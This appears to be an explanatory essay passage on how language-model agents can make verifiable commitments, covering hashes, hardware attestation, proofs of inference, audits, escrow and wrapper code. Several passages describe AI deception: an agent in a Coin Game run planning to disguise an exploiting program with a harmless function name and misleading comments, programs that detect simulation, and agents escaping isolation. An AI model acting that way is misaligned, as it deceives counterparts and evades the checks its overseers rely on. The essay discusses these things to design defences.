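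These texts fall between code and weights. Anyone can read the strategy, but the decision also depends on how an opaque model interprets it. When Glass repeated the 81 decisions with other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as reciprocal. In eight cases, a safety filter wrongly blocked the text for Chivalry, so an older model replaced Fable. Agreement was high, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

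The interpreter matters most when two copies of Mirror meet. Both follow their rule if they both share, and also if they both take, so the text doesn't determine which will happen. Löb's theorem resolves this for DupocBot, and a small chance of cooperating outright resolves it for the grounded FairBot. Opus resolved it for Mirror by reasoning that such strategies are cooperative in spirit, like tit for tat. A different model could reach the opposite result from the same text.

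Two companies that used such texts would therefore have to agree on the interpreting model, its version and its prompt, and treat them as part of the program. They would also have to guard against texts written to manipulate the interpreter. Glass told the model to follow only the dictator's strategy, but he acknowledges that deliberately misleading strategies would change how the game works.

### What a fixed program restores

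The premises of program equilibrium hold much better for ordinary code than for a language-model agent. The other player can read the whole program, compare its text with another program's, or run it. If the program has a time limit and a default action, it always gives a definite answer. A hundred instances of a model can use the same program, and updating the model that wrote it doesn't change it.

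The program doesn't need stable preferences either. A model may write a different program if someone rewords its instructions, but this happens before the players exchange programs, and both sides can examine the program that results. The principals still need settled payoffs.

Code also helps with safe Pareto improvements, since a company can submit a program that plays isomorphic games the same way. Renegotiating programs could be ordinary code too.

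For very short programs, a proof can replace the reader's judgement. Language-model agents helped Duclaux and colleagues write such proofs, and a company could submit one with its program. The other side would still have to check that the theorem describes the actual program and game.

### Misleading code

In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent's last program always followed the same simple rule. In a plan the opponent would not see, the agent proposed a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To disguise this in the code, which the opponent would see, it planned to put the prediction in a function with a harmless name and add comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of the simple rule.

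The finished program, about 60 lines long, had neither the decoy function nor the comments, and the loop that tries out each move is easy to find. A better programmer could have carried out the plan. A reader can counter such deception by removing the comments and replacing the names before reading, which lowers accuracy only slightly if other models handle obfuscated code as well as o4-mini did.

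A program might hide which opponents it defects against by calculating a number from its opponent's text and defecting if the number matches one stored in its code. A reader would see the exception but might not know which opponents it covers. The grounded FairBot avoids this problem by running the other program on FairBot's own text, which would trigger the exception if it applied to FairBot.

This protection fails if the program can check the clock or contact a server, since it could then behave differently in a simulation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not allow programs to import outside code. A real exchange would need at least that restriction and would have to give simulated and real runs the same kinds of input.

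### What doesn't fit in the program

A program for the Prisoner's Dilemma needs to output only one word, but a program for a supply negotiation might have to deal with late deliveries, faulty parts and a customer who changes the order. A program that covered all of this would be long and therefore harder to read. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in complicated games such as StarCraft.

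A program could ask a language model what to do whenever it meets something its author didn't foresee. But if the model decides whether to cooperate, the other side can't learn the decision by reading the program. The companies would again need to inspect or simulate the model.

Giving the model a narrower job can limit the damage. For example, the code could fix the price and the penalty for late delivery, and a model could judge only whether a delivery matches its description. The other side would still have to worry about that judgement, but it would know the most it could lose from a wrong answer. This suits agreements whose important promises are simple, even if negotiating them is complicated.

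Private figures such as price limits would again have to stay out of the text that the companies exchange.

The program also binds a company only in the decisions it controls. A supplier whose program charges the agreed price can still deliver late, or use what it learned from the manufacturer's code in the next negotiation. In the repeated games, the models could replace their programs after every ten moves, so each commitment lasted only that long. To commit to next year's prices, the supplier needs a program it can't withdraw before then, and the manufacturer needs assurance that the program it read is the one that runs.

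## Proving which model ran and enforcing what was promised

The manufacturer may want to know which program the supplier's agent is running, what that program will do, and whether the supplier has done what it promised. Cryptography and specialised hardware can now show which program ran, even for large language models. Escrow, deposits and courts can enforce promises about observable acts. If nobody can read the program, neither kind of tool reveals much about what it will do.

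| Tool | What it can establish | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| **Hash** | Two files are identical | Nobody can find two different files with the same hash |
| **Attestation** | A machine is running particular software | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| **Proof of inference** | An output came from a particular model and input | Mathematical assumptions |
| **Re-running** | A past output fits the declared model | A checker who has the model and the full text |
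| **Escrow, deposits and contracts** | Money changes hands if a certain event happens | Whoever reports the event, and the code or court that acts on the report |

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, computed from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number. With the standard methods, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The supplier can therefore publish a hash of its weights, prompt and scaffold to commit itself to those exact files without showing them to anyone.

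A hash alone doesn't hide a short secret. If the manufacturer published a hash of its price limit, the supplier could hash every amount from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the manufacturer can attach a long random number to the limit before hashing it. The hash stops the manufacturer from changing the limit later, but the manufacturer may have hashed a false limit.

For large files, a company can use a Merkle tree. The company cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left. It can later reveal a single piece, along with the few hashes that connect that piece to the final hash, and keep the rest of the file secret. For a file cut into a million pieces, it needs to reveal only 20 connecting hashes.

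Hashing costs almost nothing, but it applies only to files. The supplier could publish the hash of one model and run another.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation closes this gap with a chip that contains a secret signing key. When the supplier's server starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash together with a random number that the manufacturer has just sent. The random number prevents the supplier from reusing an old signed hash. The manufacturer then checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with the one it expected.

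The slowdown is small. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip, where protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% with one. But Song points out that both companies have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. If the supplier keeps the server in its own building, the chip has to withstand an attacker who can open the case. Renting the server from a cloud company reduces this risk but adds another party to trust.

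Attestation also covers only what the hardware measured. Suppose the signed statement includes the weights and the scaffold, but the scaffold fetches its prompt from a database. The supplier can then tell its agent to defect without changing the statement. The companies have to include the prompt in the measurement, or use a scaffold that rejects any prompt whose hash they haven't agreed on.

### Proofs of inference

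A proof of inference replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $y$ is the output, $W$ the weights that the company has committed to with a hash, $x$ the prompt and $r$ the seed for the random draws. Anyone can check the proof later without having the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

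These proofs rely on checking a calculation being much easier, in some cases, than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Suppose somebody claims that $AB = C$ for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random vector $v$ and test whether $A(Bv) = Cv$, which takes three million. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the test will almost certainly fail, provided $v$ is drawn from a large enough range. Proof systems extend this idea to a model's other operations, and to checkers who never see the matrices.

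Producing the proof is the difficult part, though it has become much faster. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) described methods that worked for networks the size of GPT-2. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM (2024) needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, but it costs only about 6 cents. Speeds vary widely between systems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 86 to 174 tokens a minute for another recent prover.

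Solberg's proofs suit open-weight models because they are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token.

Proving only a random part of the calculation also saves time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for blocks of the network. If a cheater altered a single block of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, the sample would include that block only about 2% of the time. Song's own system also checks random samples.

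| System | Model | Proving time | What each proof covers | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sable** | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | The whole reply | No |
| **FlashProve** | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 | By default, the one token after the window | Yes |
| ***Seal, Then Sample*** | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 s, in a single run | 5 of 163 blocks | No |
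| **FlashProve-Next** | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s for a reply that took 5.5 s to generate | Random samples of the calculation | Intended, but not fully proved |

A proof also needs exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded numbers. Solberg therefore has the server run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version scores similarly on standard tests, but its most probable token matches the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions. A manufacturer that tested the ordinary version has tested a slightly different agent from the one the server runs.

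Song keeps the ordinary arithmetic and allows for rounding errors, but under the default settings a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Those settings are reasonable for Song's purpose, which is catching a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model, but in a negotiation changing a single token can turn "accept" into "reject".

It also matters who chooses the seed. Suppose the supplier's agent cooperates with probability 0.9. If the supplier can choose the seed, it needs about ten tries to find one that makes the agent defect, and the proof for that reply is valid. Solberg requires a seed that the server didn't choose. The two companies could combine random numbers, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, with each publishing a hash of its number before seeing the other's. They also need a rule against restarting the conversation to get a new seed.

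### Re-running a sample of past outputs

Recording what the agent did and having somebody repeat part of it later takes much less computation. Rounding differs between machines, so the checker has to accept small differences.

*TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores a compact record of the model's internal state, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the same model on the finished text and compares its internal state with the record. This is faster than generating the text, because the checker already has every token and can process them together. In its tests, the method made no errors in detecting changed prompts or reduced numerical precision.

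The checker needs the weights and the complete text, including the private prompt. As Song notes, customers of a closed model never have these. An auditor could be given them, but both companies would have to trust it with their secrets.

The tolerance also lets a supplier cheat, but only on very close decisions. If "accept" and "reject" are almost equally probable, rounding in an honest run could produce either one, so the supplier could choose whichever it preferred without the auditor being able to tell. An agent negotiating near its price limit may face many such decisions.

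*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks even less. The server first uses a Merkle tree to commit to every intermediate value in the calculation. The checker picks one output at random, verifies it from the values in the layer below, then picks one of those values and repeats the process down to the input. The check starts at the output because a substitute model often differs from the real one only in its later layers, so a check at a random point could easily miss the substitution.

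The server needs only milliseconds to prepare this, and in the experiments the test always caught models that behaved very differently from the declared one. Natural attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed. But there is no proof that a cleverer forgery would fail, and the values the server reveals leak some information about the model.

Anchuri and colleagues describe a way for a referee to settle a dispute between two servers that ran the same calculation and got different results. The procedure repeatedly halves the range of steps in dispute until it finds the first step on which the servers differ, and the referee recomputes only that step. For a calculation of a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds. The procedure works only if at least one of the servers is honest.

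### Making a breach expensive

Checking a sample deters cheating only if getting caught is costly. Suppose the supplier can gain $1,000 by tampering with one reply, and an auditor checks 1% of replies. If the supplier keeps the gain even when the auditor catches it, its deposit has to be at least

$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{0.01} = \$100{,}000$$

to make tampering unprofitable. If the auditor checks 10% of replies, $10,000 is enough. The companies also have to base the deposit on the most that cheating could ever earn. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties work badly when a rare breach pays enormously, and mention one that caused a loss of $20 million.

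An escrow agent holds money and releases it when an agreed event occurs. A smart contract does the same with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Smart contracts are probably the closest thing in commercial use to programs in Tennenholtz's sense, because both sides can read the contract beforehand and neither can replace it afterwards unless its authors left themselves a way to do so.

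Smart contracts have their own problems. The operators of the computers that put transactions in order can see each transaction before it takes effect. Sun and colleagues describe how these operators profit by simulating the result and inserting their own transaction just before somebody else's. For example, an operator who sees a large order for steel could buy the steel first and sell it at a higher price. A smart contract also can't check whether the information it receives is true, so a false report that the parts have arrived would still trigger payment.

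*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that reputation can also serve as collateral, because a company that breaks a promise risks losing future business. This works badly for agents without a fixed identity, so the reputation has to belong to the principal. Otherwise, one operator can create thousands of agents and discard any that get a bad reputation.

Payment standards for agents help establish who the principal is. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user signs a "mandate" specifying what an agent may buy, and the seller can check the signature. The signature shows that somebody with the user's key approved the purchase, but not which model is negotiating or how that model will behave.

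A legal contract between the companies is slower and more expensive to enforce than escrow, but a judge can decide whether a part is of "reasonable quality" or what should happen after an unforeseen flood. Courts also need evidence. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* argues that almost any outside enforcement requires promises that somebody can check afterwards.

### One purchase from start to finish

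Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent negotiate an order for 1,000 parts. The supplier offers to charge $65 each for delivery within four weeks, or $60 if delivery is up to a week late, provided the manufacturer puts the money in escrow now. The manufacturer offers to share its confidential sales forecast so the supplier can plan production, provided the supplier doesn't use the forecast when it bargains with other customers.

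1. **Hashing.** Both companies use open-weight models. Each hashes its weights, scaffold, sampling settings and the shared part of its prompt, and gives the other company the hashes and the files. Each company's price limit stays in a separate private file, and the other company receives only a hash of it, made with a random number attached.
2. **Attestation.** Each server's chip signs a statement with these hashes, a fresh random number from the other company, and a public key. The matching private key exists only inside the protected software, so an offer signed with it must have come from that software.
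3. **Agreement.** The models exchange messages freely, but a scaffold signs only a standard form with the quantity, prices and dates, and only if the terms respect its company's limit. The deal is binding once both scaffolds have signed the same form.
4. **Escrow.** The manufacturer pays in $65,000, and the supplier adds a deposit of $10,000.
5. **Delivery.** An independent warehouse counts and tests the parts, then signs a report. If the parts are on time, the supplier gets $65,000 and its deposit. If they are up to a week late, it gets $60,000 and its deposit, and the manufacturer gets $5,000 back. Otherwise the manufacturer gets the whole $75,000.
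6. **Audit.** An auditor who has promised confidentiality later re-runs a random sample of both agents' messages.

The size of the deposit determines how high a competing offer must be before the supplier profits from breaking the deal. If the supplier sells the parts to another customer, it loses its $10,000 deposit, so it comes out ahead only if that customer offers more than $75,000. To deter the supplier from accepting offers above that amount, the manufacturer needs a contract that lets it sue for its full losses.

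Hashing and attestation add little to the promises about price and delivery. Even if the supplier had secretly switched models after signing, the escrow agent would have paid out by the same rules. It hardly matters which program made a promise when somebody can observe the promised act and enough money is at stake.

The promise about the forecast is different because the supplier needs that information to plan production, so the forecast has to leave the protected software and reach the factory's staff. If only the sales agent needed it, attested software could delete it after the talks, as *Conditional Recall* proposes. Suppose the supplier raises its price for another customer a month later. It may have done so because the forecast showed that parts would soon be scarce, or because steel now costs more. The escrow agent can't tell which, and a court would struggle to find out.

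The manufacturer could ask for a promise that is easier to check, such as a fixed price list for all customers over the next three months. That would protect the manufacturer better, but it would also prevent price changes unrelated to the forecast, so the supplier would probably want something in return.

### A known model can still be unpredictable

Attestation restores part of what program equilibrium needs. CliqueBot's rule works again because the files a company discloses have to be the ones it runs. If the attestation covers everything that affects the agent's decision, a company also can't deviate by changing its program, for example by rewriting the prompt, without the other side noticing.

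Proof of identity also makes past behaviour more informative. Suppose an agent has kept its promise in 1,000 deals, and attestation shows that it was the same program every time. If the deals were independent and similar to the next one, an agent with a breach rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. Without proof of identity, the supplier could have built the record with one model and sent another to the next negotiation.

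But a spotless record in small deals is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a deal worth a hundred times as much. Attestation also would not have exposed the model that promoted a cloud provider only to enterprise customers, because the model uses the same weights for all customers and every proof of inference would be valid.

Hashes also don't show whether a change is harmless. Fixing a typo and adding an instruction to cheat both produce a new hash, and if the files are secret, the manufacturer can't tell which happened. If it can read the prompt, it will recognise a blunt instruction to cheat but may not foresee the effect of a subtle change in wording.

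Proofs that hide the weights are even weaker evidence about behaviour, because the hidden model could be almost anything. Song cites work on "hollow" models, nominally large networks whose weights leave most of the network doing no real computation. A proof would correctly show that a hollow model's output came from the committed weights, and it would show the same for a model that its owner had trained to cheat from the beginning.

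These tools therefore restore identity and enforcement, but they don't help anyone understand the model.

### A small wrapper as the readable program

One reply is that the other side doesn't have to understand the model if a small piece of ordinary code, called a wrapper, limits what the model can do. The wrapper is the part of the scaffold that holds the signing key and the payment details, so the model can propose an action but only the wrapper can carry it out.

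```
def decide(offer, my_hash, their_hash, limit):
    if their_hash != my_hash:
        return "no deal"
    if offer.price > limit or offer.quantity > 1000:
        return "no deal"
    return ask_model(offer)   # only "accept" or "no deal"
```

The hashes here cover only the wrappers, and the two servers' chips attest to them. (A shared wrapper would also need the seller's version of the price rule, which this sketch leaves out.) The wrapper applies CliqueBot's rule but avoids most of its brittleness, because the companies can use different models and private prompts, and update them whenever they like, without changing the wrapper's hash.

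A wrapper of a few dozen lines is also short enough for a formal proof. The proof would treat the model's answer as unknown and show that no answer can make the wrapper sign a price above the limit. This is much easier than proving anything about the model. The other side then reads the wrapper as the program, with the model's answer as one of its inputs.

This works well for promises that the wrapper can carry out itself, such as charging an agreed price or paying into escrow. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where those acts count as cooperation, neither company has to estimate how often the other's model cooperates. But the model still decides what to do within its limits. If the manufacturer's limit is $70, its model may accept $70 when it could have got $65. This matters mostly to the manufacturer, since the supplier only needs to know that an accepted deal will hold.

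The wrapper also has to be the model's only way to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way around their isolation, and an agent with a second email account or an employee's password could bypass even a perfectly verified wrapper. Attestation would confirm that the wrapper was running, but not that the model had no other way to act.

Even permitted messages can do damage. A model might use ordinary sentences to reveal the forecast, make a threat, or agree with a rival's agent to keep prices high. A wrapper that allowed only standard forms would prevent most of this, but then the agents couldn't discuss why a delivery might be late or propose a solution the form didn't include, which is much of the reason to use a language model.

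### Stronger commitments also strengthen threats

Hammond and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that credible commitments can also make threats more effective. In Chicken, a driver who visibly removes the steering wheel will win if the other driver can still swerve. An attested program that always dares has the same effect. With the payoffs used earlier, its owner gets 5 and the other player gets 1.

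Extortion works in the same way. The competitor threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless the manufacturer leaves the local market. Leaving would cost the manufacturer $400, and the advertisements would cost it $500. Without a commitment, the manufacturer has good reason to refuse, because the competitor would gain nothing by spending the $100 after a refusal. But if the competitor locks the $100 in a smart contract that automatically pays for the advertisements unless the manufacturer leaves by Friday, the manufacturer loses less by leaving.

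The manufacturer could protect itself by committing first, for example with an attested wrapper that rejects every such demand. A competitor that knew this would gain nothing by locking up its money. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit first. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to do so, perhaps by flooding a network so that a mediator never receives the other side's commitment. If both sides commit before seeing what the other has done, the advertisements run, the manufacturer loses $500 and the competitor loses $100.

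The same tools could make such conflicts less harmful. The manufacturer could use attestation to show the competitor that its scaffold treats burnt money like hostile advertisements, as a surrogate goal requires. Escrow could guarantee the payments in a token game. But these arrangements have to be in place before anyone makes an unconditional threat, and a party that expects to win by threatening has little reason to wait for them.

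The choice of enforcer can also help prevent extortion. A court can refuse to enforce a contract whose purpose is extortion, and an escrow company can decline to handle it. But an ordinary smart contract carries out whatever its code specifies, and neither the victim nor an extortionist who has changed their mind may be able to stop it.
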